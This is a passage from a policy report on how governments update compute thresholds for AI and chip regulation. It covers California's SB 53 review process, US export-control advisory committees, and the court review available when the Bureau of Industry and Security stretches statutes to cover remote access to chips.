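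An earlier draft tried to make the threshold adjust automatically. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a May 2024 version that covered models likely to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. The law would still have applied if better algorithms later let a developer reach that performance with 10^25 operations. But developers would have had to predict a model's scores before training it. Legislators replaced this definition with fixed numbers and a yearly review.

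Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and wrote that "adaptability is critical". The expert group he then appointed advised lawmakers to provide ways to replace the metric as well as the threshold value (veto message and report both quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

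The successor, SB 53, became law a year after the veto with a weaker review. Earlier versions let the state's Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a letter from the bill's supporters, recorded by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the Attorney General could include only "well-resourced" developers at the frontier and had to ask the Legislature for a new law to cover anyone else. The Assembly committee lists the removal of this power among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

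The job went instead to the California Department of Technology, which oversees the state's IT projects. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, it "shall make recommendations about whether and how to update" three definitions: "frontier model", which contains the threshold of 10^26 operations; "frontier developer"; and "large frontier developer", which adds annual revenue above $500 million. The department sends its report to the Legislature. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that a change takes effect only if the Legislature adopts it, and the review provision does not require legislators to vote on the recommendations or respond to them.

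### What the department has to weigh

The two California texts gave their reviewers different aims. Under SB 1047, the agency would have adjusted the threshold to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, the department is to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As with the EU threshold, tracking risk means lowering the number over time, while tracking the frontier means raising it. The Assembly committee justified SB 53's review by citing the risk that dangerous models will need less compute, which fits SB 1047's aim better. The department should probably follow the statute rather than the committee's reasoning. The law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that models behind the frontier may become dangerous, but leave them to future legislation.

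The committee also said the department could recommend criteria based on a model's capabilities. The statute makes that difficult by requiring the department to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The department must also align its advice with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the Act's purposes.

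SB 53 closes two gaps in earlier rules by counting whole-number operations and including fine-tuning. But it is unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another company's model must count the compute of the original training run. Lawfare gives the example of Airbnb, which uses the Chinese model Qwen. If the original compute counts, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by adapting a model for customer service. If it does not, companies could offer products close to the frontier with little oversight. Lawfare suggests counting all the compute but narrowing the definition of a frontier developer.

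The definition also does not account for inference scaling. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds the same gap in the EU threshold and the executive order. In his example, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if it samples many answers or reasons for longer.

SB 53 will give the department little of the evidence it needs. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, but the law does not require the report to include training compute. They must report serious safety incidents involving frontier models, but the law only encourages them to report incidents involving other models. Officials will therefore hear least about models just below the threshold, although incidents involving those models would be the best evidence that the threshold is too high. SB 1047 had a similar weakness because it required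 the agency to consider the compute used for dangerous models that the law already covered.

The process is also slow. The department accepted outside comments for its first report until 1 June 2026. If it reports on 1 January 2027 and a new threshold takes a year from introduction to taking effect, as SB 53 did, the threshold will apply from 1 January 2028, 19 months after comments closed. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they will be about thirteen times larger after those 19 months. The Legislature could save a few months by passing an urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds majority in each house. In August 2026, the state's register of required reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing.

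### The same threshold in three states

New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow SB 53's definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Three state laws are therefore now modeled on a compute threshold that President Biden's staff chose as a stopgap in 2023. That threshold will be more than four years old in January 2028, when Illinois starts requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

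Crowell & Moring note that these laws cover practically every major frontier developer, because they apply to anyone whose models are available to users in the three states. This makes the shared threshold easier to lower than to raise. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, a developer with a model trained on 5 × 10^26 operations would no longer be covered by SB 53 but would still have duties in New York and Illinois, including an independent audit in Illinois that California does not require. But if one state lowered its threshold to 10^25, developers elsewhere would have to comply or withdraw their models from that state. One state's recommendation to raise the threshold would therefore do little to reduce developers' duties unless the other states followed or Congress replaced the state laws.

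### When the reviewer fails

A legislature can let officials change the threshold, ask them for advice, or require whoever changes it to report the reasons. The presidents' reports to Congress on supercomputer exports are an example of the last approach.

| | Power to change the number | Duty to advise | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Executive Order 14110; SB 1047 | SB 53 | Supercomputer notice levels |
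| Reviewer is late | Old number stays | Old number stays, but legislators can act without the advice | Old number stays until the report arrives and the waiting period ends |
| Reviewer lacks staff | Officials keep the old number or choose a new one on weak evidence | Legislators get a thin report that they can easily ignore | Change goes ahead with a poor public justification |
| Reviewer is abolished | A statutory number stays, with nobody to update it | Number stays, and only legislators review it | Changes stop until the legislature assigns the duty to someone else |

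If the agency had missed the first deadline, an explicit provision of SB 1047 would have kept the original thresholds in force until the agency adopted a regulation. A dispute over appointments to the board could also have kept them in force, because the board would have had to approve the agency's numbers.

Staffing is a risk in California even though SB 53's reviewer only gives advice. The Senate analysis estimates that the bill would cost the Justice Department about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants, but gives no figure for the Department of Technology's review. The estimates seem to date from the version that gave the Attorney General the larger role, so perhaps nobody had yet estimated the review's cost.

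An executive order differs most from a statute when the review is abolished. President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended both the threshold and the duty to update it. SB 53's threshold would remain in force if its reviewer were abolished, but it could then stay there long after it had stopped identifying frontier models. Kumar and Manning expect dozens of models to exceed it by the end of 2028. The revenue test would still limit SB 53's heaviest duties to large companies, but many of the models those companies had to assess would no longer be near the frontier.

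The earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of who has legal duties, but only within the group of well-resourced developers at the frontier. An official could have raised the threshold without waiting for the Legislature, but could not have extended the law to small companies. That limit met much of opponents' reasonable concern that companies could not be sure how an official would use the power. Under the final version, even a routine change to the number requires a vote of both houses and the governor's signature.

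## Advisory committees and horizon-scanning units

A regulator can review a rule on schedule and still miss a new kind of hardware if nobody tells it that the hardware matters. In the United States, the job of alerting the regulator belongs mostly to committees that advise the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Many of their members work for companies whose products BIS controls. In July 2007, fifteen years before BIS controlled AI chips, one committee discussed how to count graphics processors. By late November 2026, BIS no longer listed that committee on its website.

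### Who advises BIS

The Bureau of Industry and Security's technical advisory committees advise on the "technical parameters" of export controls, which include metrics and thresholds, according to the bureau's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)*. Under the bureau's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 730* (2025), a company whose products face national-security controls, or may soon face them, can ask the Commerce Secretary to set up a committee.

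Two committees matter most for compute rules. The Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC) advises on electronics, computers and telecommunications, including changes to existing entries on the control list. The Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC), which Congress required in Section 1758, looks for technologies that may develop over the next five or ten years. The table draws on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2025) and its *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026).

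| | ISTAC | ETTAC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum membership | 60 | 50 |
| Security clearance | Secret, or the level the work requires | Top Secret with access to compartmented intelligence, or the Energy Department's Q clearance |
| Meetings | Quarterly, unless the chair finds one unnecessary | At least every 120 days |
| Records | Open to the public, with the usual exemptions | Exempt from disclosure rules for advisory committees |
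| Estimated yearly cost | $53,182 | $27,498 |
| Staff support | 0.3 of a person-year | 0.3 of a person-year |

Committee members are unpaid, and those from industry can serve no more than four years in a row. A BIS employee approves the agenda, attends every meeting and can end it. The committees' advice goes through an assistant secretary to the head of BIS, who doesn't have to follow it.

ETTAC had ten members in March 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC)*. Six were academics, and none worked for Nvidia or AMD. The four from industry worked for the equipment maker Applied Materials, the defence contractors Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics, and Qualcomm, which sells AI chips for data centres.

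### From a proposal to a threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee* (2007), the minutes of the committee's meeting that July, describes how members tried to change the rules. They drafted amendments to the Wassenaar list, and a BIS official told them to submit even rough versions by mid-August if they wanted BIS to consider them for 2008. If BIS and the other agencies agreed, the United States would propose the change to the other governments, which voted in December. A draft from August 2007 could therefore have reached the Wassenaar list in December 2008. At the pace of later changes, it would have become American law four to eight months after that, about two years after a member wrote it.

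Of the eight proposals in the minutes, seven would have loosened or removed a control, and the eighth clarified a control's scope. One proposal would have raised a limit on optical-fibre technology from 8 light signals per band to 40. Another would have doubled certain bit-length thresholds, which one member called obsolete because companies no longer designed products to meet them.

Members did not get everything they asked for. One proposal would have deleted entry 4A003.g, the control on equipment for linking computers, but the entry was still on the EU list in 2025. It is unclear whether BIS, another agency or another government stopped the deletion. The committee had also shown some restraint in April 2007, when it found no technical justification yet for relaxing a telecommunications limit of 15 gigabits per second.

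### The question about accelerators

An accelerator is a processor that takes over work a computer's main processor does slowly. At the July 2007 meeting, Henry Brandt of IBM discussed how to count accelerators in Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), the metric BIS had adopted fifteen months earlier. An Intel design for connecting processors had prompted the talk, but the question applied to any computer with accelerators. He covered mathematical accelerators, graphics processors and chips built for a single algorithm. The committee could not settle how to count field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits customers can reconfigure, so it set up a working group under Brandt.

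The question was timely because Nvidia had that year released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics chips for general calculations. The chips did not yet have circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, so they would have added nothing to a computer's APP.

ISTAC put a review of APP on its agenda for February 2008, along with quantum computing and three-dimensional chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Partially Closed Meeting* (2008). What the working group recommended is unclear, but the formula continued to count only 64-bit operations.

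In 2007, members were discussing how to rate a computer that contained accelerators. Although they weren't asking whether someone might use thousands of graphics chips to train AI models, they had identified a weakness in the metric while officials still had more than a decade to correct it.

At the same meeting, a speaker from AMD explained that new management systems would let an administrator do remotely anything they could do at the server. The committee treated this as a question about encryption. Its response shows how a committee can hear about a technical change and consider only the effect on the rule already under discussion. BIS's first rule on remote access to AI chips came nineteen years later, but the talk was hardly a warning about renting computing power, which is different from managing a server.

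### Meetings in 2025 and 2026

BIS scheduled four ISTAC meetings for 2025 but cancelled the February and October ones. The April and August meetings appear to have gone ahead. ETTAC's calendar shows meetings in March, April and August, and a cancelled meeting in November.

The public sessions became much shorter. A notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) scheduled an hour for ISTAC's open session in April, and the Federal Register's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee* (2025) scheduled 40 minutes for August. But Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025) reported in September that the public parts of the last five committee meetings had each lasted less than a minute, with all lines muted. According to BIS's calendar, those five included the August meetings of ISTAC and ETTAC. Observers traced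 the change to a public session in June, when a BIS employee mentioned an unpublished rule on subsidiaries of restricted companies.

BIS cancelled every committee meeting it had planned for the rest of the year. The government shutdown probably explains most of the cancellations, but it ended on 12 November, and BIS also cancelled a meeting in December.

The Federal Register then announced an ETTAC meeting for 2 June 2026, open to the public for fifteen minutes and closed for the rest of the day. If ETTAC had not met since August, the gap was ten months, although its current charter calls for a meeting at least every 120 days.

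ISTAC may no longer exist. In March 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) page *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC)* showed only "Coming soon" in place of members' names. BIS still listed six committees at the end of May, but by late November it listed only ETTAC and a new committee on deregulation and simplification, with no upcoming meetings for either. In August the new committee had no charter or named members, according to BIS's *Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee (DASTAC)*. ISTAC's charter was due to run until June 2027, and BIS does not appear to have explained the change.

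Now that ISTAC is gone, no committee has the specific job of advising whether existing thresholds for chips and computers are out of date, since ETTAC's main task is to find new technologies. The deregulation committee might take up the question.

The public record of ISTAC's last known meetings is also limited. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *TAC Meeting Schedule* (2025) linked to minutes for ETTAC's March meeting and two other committees' April meetings, but not for ISTAC's.

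### The Emerging Technology Division

BIS also has its own specialists in an Emerging Technology Division, which evaluates technologies for possible control under Section 1758. According to the BIS page *Emerging Technology Division*, staff combine intelligence with global trade data and consult industry through ETTAC. They can therefore check a company's claim that foreign rivals already sell a product.

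BIS does not say how many people work in the division. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, put the whole agency's staff at 500 and report that many senior career officials have left. They include Kevin Kurland, who left after 28 years, and Matthew Borman, an influential export-control official for decades, according to Business Standard's *Trump admin pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles*.

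New funding is going mainly to enforcement. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement and the protection of sensitive technologies in the 2026 fiscal year. For 2027 it requested a further $215 million, which would more than double the enforcement team and add specialised engineers. The engineers would help prosecute violations of existing rules rather than look for hardware that the rules miss.

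The division publishes a list of 14 critical technology areas from an August 2026 White House strategy. A photonic or analog chip would fit under two of them, "future computing technologies" and "semiconductors and microelectronics", but the list, like BIS's 2018 notice, contains no metrics or thresholds.

### Advisers in the European Union and Britain

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, can hire outside specialists for a particular question. Between September 2024 and June 2025, it coordinated a worldwide pool of experts on general-purpose AI. They produced six studies, including one on adjusting the training-compute threshold. The Commission reports that this work informed its July 2025 guidelines for AI developers.

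The AI Act also created a scientific panel of experts who, unlike BIS's committee members, must be independent of AI providers. In 2025 the Commission invited applications for 60 places. Under Article 68, panel members help the AI Office develop evaluation methods and advise it on which models pose systemic risk. They can also send the office a qualified alert about a particular model.

The alert procedure is poorly suited to hardware changes, because the panel would usually have to wait until a developer had used the new chip to train a model. The panel's power to advise on classification is more useful, since it could tell the AI Office that floating-point operations had become a poor measure even if no single model justified an alert.

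The AI Office can also request the records that developers must keep of the computing resources they used for training. A company using an unfamiliar type of arithmetic would therefore have to explain how it calculated the total, but the Office's small evaluation unit would still have to examine the calculation.

Britain's Regulatory Horizons Council, whose members are part-time, advises the government on how to regulate new technologies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Regulatory Horizons Council (RHC) Member* (2026) advertised two posts at two days a month and £380 a day. The council published a report on regulating quantum technologies in February 2024, and British export controls on quantum computers took effect that April. The report came too late to have prompted the controls, which a different department administers.

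The science department has since created a larger pool of advisers, the College of Experts, for quick advice, workshops and peer review. The department chose 71 members from nearly 1,200 applicants, according to Thales's *UK* (2026). One member is the chief AI officer of Thales's British business, so Britain too takes advice from people whose employers sell sensitive technology.

### Company interests and technical knowledge

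Companies complain when a low threshold means they need licences for ordinary products, but they have no comparable reason to report that a powerful new product needs no licence. Committees of exporters should therefore be good at spotting thresholds that ordinary products have overtaken, but poor at spotting outdated metrics and gaps in definitions. The 2007 proposals fit this pattern, since none would have tightened a control. The accelerator discussion is only a partial exception, because the companies also needed to know how to rate their own computers.

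Without industry, however, officials would often learn about products too late and misunderstand them. Chip designers know what their companies plan to sell in two years and how a proposed metric might fail. One proposal in 2007 would have exempted wireless devices with a nominal range of up to 100 metres. Committee members pointed out that range depended heavily on the surroundings and that a user could extend it with an external antenna. Without them, officials would have needed their own radio engineers to spot the problem. The members discussed exempting devices that met certain technical standards instead.

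The departures from BIS make both objections more serious. An agency that loses its experts relies more on companies for information and is less able to check it. Timura and Toussaint, lawyers writing for exporters, see the loss of institutional memory as a chance for companies to argue for different controls, including in private. They also expect BIS's rules to be less technically complex. Simple rules are easier to update but may leave manufacturers more ambiguities to exploit.

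The charters offer some protection against bias. ETTAC's charter requires BIS to balance members by company size, location and products as far as feasible. Members must also sign nondisclosure agreements. But members from outside government serve as representatives, so BIS expects them to speak for their industries. The ethics rules for government employees do not apply to them. A nondisclosure agreement does little to stop members from using what they learn about a planned threshold to benefit their own companies.

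Closed meetings protect trade secrets and make it harder for buyers to stockpile before a rule takes effect. They also prevent competitors and independent researchers from correcting self-serving claims. Borman told Export Compliance Daily that public sessions had let officials hear from people who weren't on the committees. Another former official remembered useful suggestions from two freight forwarders who had dialled in.

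A bill that Representative Michael McCaul introduced in April 2026 would change the advisory committees' membership and make their meetings less secret. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026) would require a committee on computing, covering semiconductors, AI and quantum computers. National-security experts, industry specialists and academics would each hold a third of the seats. BIS would have to send minutes to two congressional committees within 30 days of each meeting. Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim introduced a Senate version in June, according to *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026).

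The equal split is a sensible way to limit company influence, because academics and security experts have less reason than companies do to overlook a product that escapes the controls. But academics may know little about unreleased chips, and many depend on companies for research funding or equipment.

### Failing to see and failing to act

In the best-documented cases, someone raised the issue well before the government changed the rule.

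| Development | When someone raised it | What the rule-maker did | Time to that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of ordinary computers | Commerce Department advisers, May 1999 | Raised the threshold several times; in April 2006 adopted a formula that left ordinary clusters out | 83 months |
| Accelerators, including graphics processors | ISTAC, July 2007 | Controlled AI chips with a new metric in October 2022 | 183 months |
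| Quantum computers | ISTAC agenda, February 2008 | Controlled the more capable machines in September 2024 | 199 months |
| AI chips as a possible target | BIS, November 2018 | Controlled them in October 2022 | 47 months |
| Too many models above the EU threshold | Joint Research Centre study, October 2025 | No change by late November 2026 | 13 months so far |

A long interval is sometimes defensible. In 2008 there was no commercial quantum computer to control, and waiting let governments choose a metric that included error rates. Officials were warned about clusters but concluded that they could not control machines built from ordinary parts. The accelerator case is harder to defend, because the committee had found a problem in a metric already in use, and the metric stayed the same.

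Committee minutes don't record changes that nobody noticed, so these cases probably make governments look more observant than they are. Officials may also notice a technology once and then lose track of it, as BIS seems to have done with AI chips between its 2018 and 2020 notices.

More horizon scanning would help officials notice changes, but it would do little when they already know about a change and don't act. Felice Laird, a trade consultant, used a public session in June 2025 to urge BIS to replace or formally revoke the AI Diffusion Rule. She told Export Compliance Daily that she never received a reply, and BIS took another seventeen months to revoke the rule. The House bill would at least put such advice on record by requiring each committee to send Congress and four government departments a yearly assessment with recommendations, but it would not require BIS to respond to them.

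## What courts allow when US agencies stretch old statutes over new hardware

Officials who learn of a hardware change can rewrite the rule or announce that its existing words cover the new product. An announcement is quicker, and until 2024 it also had a good chance of surviving in court, because American judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges no longer have to, but Congress has shielded export controls from most ordinary lawsuits, so this legal change matters less for chip controls than for most federal rules.

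### From Chevron to Loper Bright

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a judge first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question in dispute. If it had, that answer applied. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen. In *Chevron* itself, the Supreme Court let the Environmental Protection Agency change its reading of a "source" of air pollution, so that the term could mean a whole plant instead of each piece of equipment in it.

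The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Owners of herring boats had objected to a rule that made them pay up to $710 a day for observers to monitor their catch. The fisheries statute let the government require observers but did not specify who paid for them in this fishery, and a lower court had interpreted that gap as leaving the choice to the agency. The Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. It relied on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. Section 706 of the act requires a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law".

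Congress can still leave a decision to an agency, for example by telling it to define a term or set "appropriate" limits. A judge then checks that the agency stayed within the authority Congress gave it and gave sensible reasons. Thresholds are well suited to this kind of delegation. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), judges may also give weight to an agency's reading of a statute if they find it persuasive. A reading the agency has held for many years is more persuasive than one it has just adopted in place of another.

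A separate doctrine covers an agency's reading of its own regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a Vietnam veteran disputed how the Department of Veterans Affairs had read the word "relevant" in a rule about service records. The Court let judges keep deferring to agencies' readings, but in fewer cases. Before deferring, a judge must try every ordinary tool of interpretation and still find the regulation ambiguous. The agency's reading must be reasonable and carefully considered, come from officials who speak for the agency, and draw on its expertise. Officials must not have adopted the reading for a lawsuit or surprised people who had relied on an earlier one.

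The Supreme Court has required agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. It applied this "major questions doctrine" in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that a provision on power-plant emissions did not let the EPA push the whole country's electricity supply away from coal.

### Why export control differs

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of "items", meaning goods, software and technology. It requires officials to keep a list of controlled items, and another of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security or foreign policy. It sets no metric or threshold, so even under *Loper Bright*, a judge would probably leave the choice between a TPP of 4,800 and one of 6,000 to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

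Courts will rarely decide whether an export rule on chips exceeds its statute. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), 50 U.S.C. 4821, exempts functions under ECRA from the rulemaking procedures of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). It also exempts them from APA sections 701 to 706, which let people sue over unlawful agency action and include the provision the Supreme Court relied on in *Loper Bright*, section 706. An exporter therefore cannot use the APA to argue that the agency ignored evidence or explained itself badly when it set a chip threshold, which is how companies challenge most federal rules.

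An exporter can still claim that BIS exceeded its statutory powers, but such claims seldom succeed, as the Supreme Court acknowledged in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The Court wrote that a challenger must show that the agency acted entirely in excess of its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute.

The federal appeals court in Washington had already applied a similar test to ECRA twice in 2022. In *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce*, FedEx argued that Commerce could not punish a carrier for unknowingly aiding an illegal export. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo*, a Chinese clothing maker argued that Commerce could not restrict exports to it over alleged forced labour. Both companies lost because they could not point to a clear limit in the Act that Commerce had crossed. This test is more generous to agencies than *Chevron* was, because an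 agency's reading only has to avoid an obvious conflict with the statute, whereas *Chevron* required it to be reasonable.

Courts review constitutional claims more fully. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. That ruling is of little use in challenging a speed limit for chips, but it might have helped a challenge to the AI Diffusion Rule's control on the trained parameters of AI models, which BIS has now removed. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), defendants in a criminal case under the 1979 export statute argued that Congress had given officials too much power with too little court supervision. The appeals court disagreed, noting that judges could still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded their authority.

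### The remote-access rule as a test

BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies stretches ECRA further than any of its other chip controls. No lawsuit against the rule was publicly known by early December, when companies still had more than six weeks to comment.

According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS's earlier advice that selling computing capacity was not an export dates from a January 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting" anything to the user. When Congress wrote ECRA in 2018, it defined "export" in almost the same words, to include the "shipment or transmission" of an item out of the United States. A challenger could argue that Congress knew how BIS read those words and adopted that reading. BIS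 could answer that a definition introduced by "includes" is not a complete list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. WilmerHale reads it as an apparent claim to wider power, because BIS now regulates a service that foreign companies provide, in addition to chip exports. ECRA lets the government control some activities that are not exports, but only when "United States persons" carry them out in connection with listed subjects such as nuclear weapons and foreign intelligence services. A Malaysian company running a data centre in Johor is not a US person, so BIS has to connect each duty in the rule to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. How well it can do so depends on where the chips are and who already uses them.

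The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the strongest legal authority over chips that have not yet shipped. An American supplier that sends servers to Johor is exporting an item in the ordinary sense, and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) expressly allows controls based on end use. BIS can require a licence if the supplier knows that the data centre will serve Chinese customers above the threshold. It can also attach conditions to a licence, as it did in January 2026 when it made buyers of the H200 screen their remote users.

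*Chips already abroad whose use changes* are a closer case. Suppose the Johor data centre bought its chips to serve local banks and two years later rents them to a Chinese AI company. No chip has moved, but ECRA defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user "within the same foreign country". BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* added the term to the regulations before Congress put it into the Act. BIS now treats this kind of switch as an in-country transfer, which is a fair reading of "end use". The Chinese company might reply that it is in Beijing, so the change did not happen within one country, and that it is using a service rather than an item. BIS could answer that the item stays in Malaysia and its use there has changed.

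*Chips abroad that already served Chinese customers* are BIS's weakest case. The data centre must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", although nobody has exported anything and the use has not changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition the licence would lift. The threat may still work, because data centres need new chips every few years and BIS can lawfully refuse licences for those.

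The rule applies only to what the statute's words cover. A chip in Texas has not been exported, and an in-country transfer can only happen in a foreign country. As National Law Review points out, the text therefore does not cover a Chinese company that rents from a data centre inside the United States.

BIS has also reinterpreted one of its own regulations, the 2023 licence requirement for chips sent "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now says the requirement has covered the largest of these rentals from the start. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review objects that BIS has in effect made its prohibition retroactive.

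Under *Kisor*, the timing would hurt BIS most. In January 2026, Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) still described BIS as not considering cloud services to be exports. On 31 May, BIS issued guidance on this licence requirement. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the guidance resolved doubts about whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still needed licences. Holland & Knight (2026) summarises the requirement as applying to chips "destined to" companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Less than six months later, in a passage Holland & Knight quote, BIS declared that the requirement had "never been limited only to" shipments destined to such companies as recipients or end users.

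The Supreme Court faced a similar reversal in *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012). The Labor Department had decided that drug companies owed their sales staff overtime, after decades without objecting to the industry's practice. The Court refused to defer to the department's new reading because it would have made companies liable for conduct they had no reason to think unlawful. BIS was silent for a much shorter time, but its advice of 2009 and 2014 contradicted its new position.

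### The power Congress has not granted

The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would explicitly give BIS the missing authority. The House text covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk, which Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes as a condition of extending controls to remote access. Coverage would not depend on where the data centre is, so unlike the November rule, the bill could cover chips in Texas.

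Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office, justifies the bill on the ground that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access". BIS had lobbied for the bill, according to WilmerHale, apparently on the premise that it needed new authority. *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a June endorsement from the advocacy group FDD Action, argued that the bill was needed to close a loophole. The Senate had not passed the bill when BIS issued its rule, and it lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

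A challenger would certainly cite this history, but it is limited evidence that BIS lacks the power. Legislators sometimes explicitly grant a power that already exists to end an argument about it, and the Supreme Court warned in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990) against reading much into failed bills. BIS's own lobbying hurts its case more than the Senate's inaction does, because a judge deciding how persuasive an agency's reading is will consider when the agency adopted it.

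Congress has filled a gap in the Export Control Reform Act before. In December 2022 it let the Bureau of Industry and Security control US persons' support for foreign military, security and intelligence services, where the Act had mentioned only military intelligence. Express authority like this is safer in court than a stretched definition, but using it can still take time. The Bureau's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed rules under the new power 19 months after Congress granted it.

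A narrower bill deals with American data centres. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June. The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, but would not itself require anyone to get a licence.

### Compute rules under other statutes

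ECRA's exemption covers only what officials do under ECRA. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed two compute rules under other laws, so the exemption would not have covered either.

| Statute | Compute rule | Public comment before the rule | Ordinary court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA | Chip thresholds; remote access | Not required | Excluded |
| Defense Production Act | Reports on large training runs and clusters | Required by that Act, with exceptions | Available |
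| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Not required if the rule concerns foreign affairs | Available against the agency |

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to secure military supplies, lets the government gather information that is "necessary or appropriate" for administering the Act. Words like "appropriate" still leave an agency discretion after *Loper Bright*, but a judge would have to decide independently whether safety tests on a commercial chatbot are closely enough related to defence production. BIS argued that the military needs to know what the AI industry can supply. That argument more easily justifies asking about a developer's computing clusters than about everything its model might do.

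Commerce relied on the emergency-powers statute for the cloud rule, which would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Supreme Court has since read that statute narrowly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (20 February 2026), it held 6–3 that the President's emergency power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs.

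Identity checks would probably survive that decision. The emergency statute expressly lets the President demand records and reports on the transactions it covers, but does not mention tariffs. The cloud rule's defenders would still have to show that renting computing time is a covered transaction, meaning a dealing in "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), an appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to hold that certain self-running programs on a blockchain were not property, because nobody could own or control them. A cloud contract looks much more like property, since the customer pays for it and can enforce it.

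The tariff decision does not apply directly to chip controls, which rest on ECRA, but the votes suggest how the justices might treat a major-questions challenge to those controls. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough, and the dissenters objected to using the doctrine in foreign affairs at all. An exporter who invoked it against BIS would therefore start without a clear majority. But all six justices in the majority refused to let a president's emergency declaration expand the meaning of a broad verb, so BIS could not count on them to expand the meaning of "export" either.

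### One new chip, three legal routes

Suppose an American company develops an accelerator that calculates with varying voltages. In 2027 it sells 500 of the chips to a Chinese AI developer for $10 million, believing that entry 3A090 covers only chips with "digital processing units". In January 2028 BIS decides that accelerators like this one need a licence.

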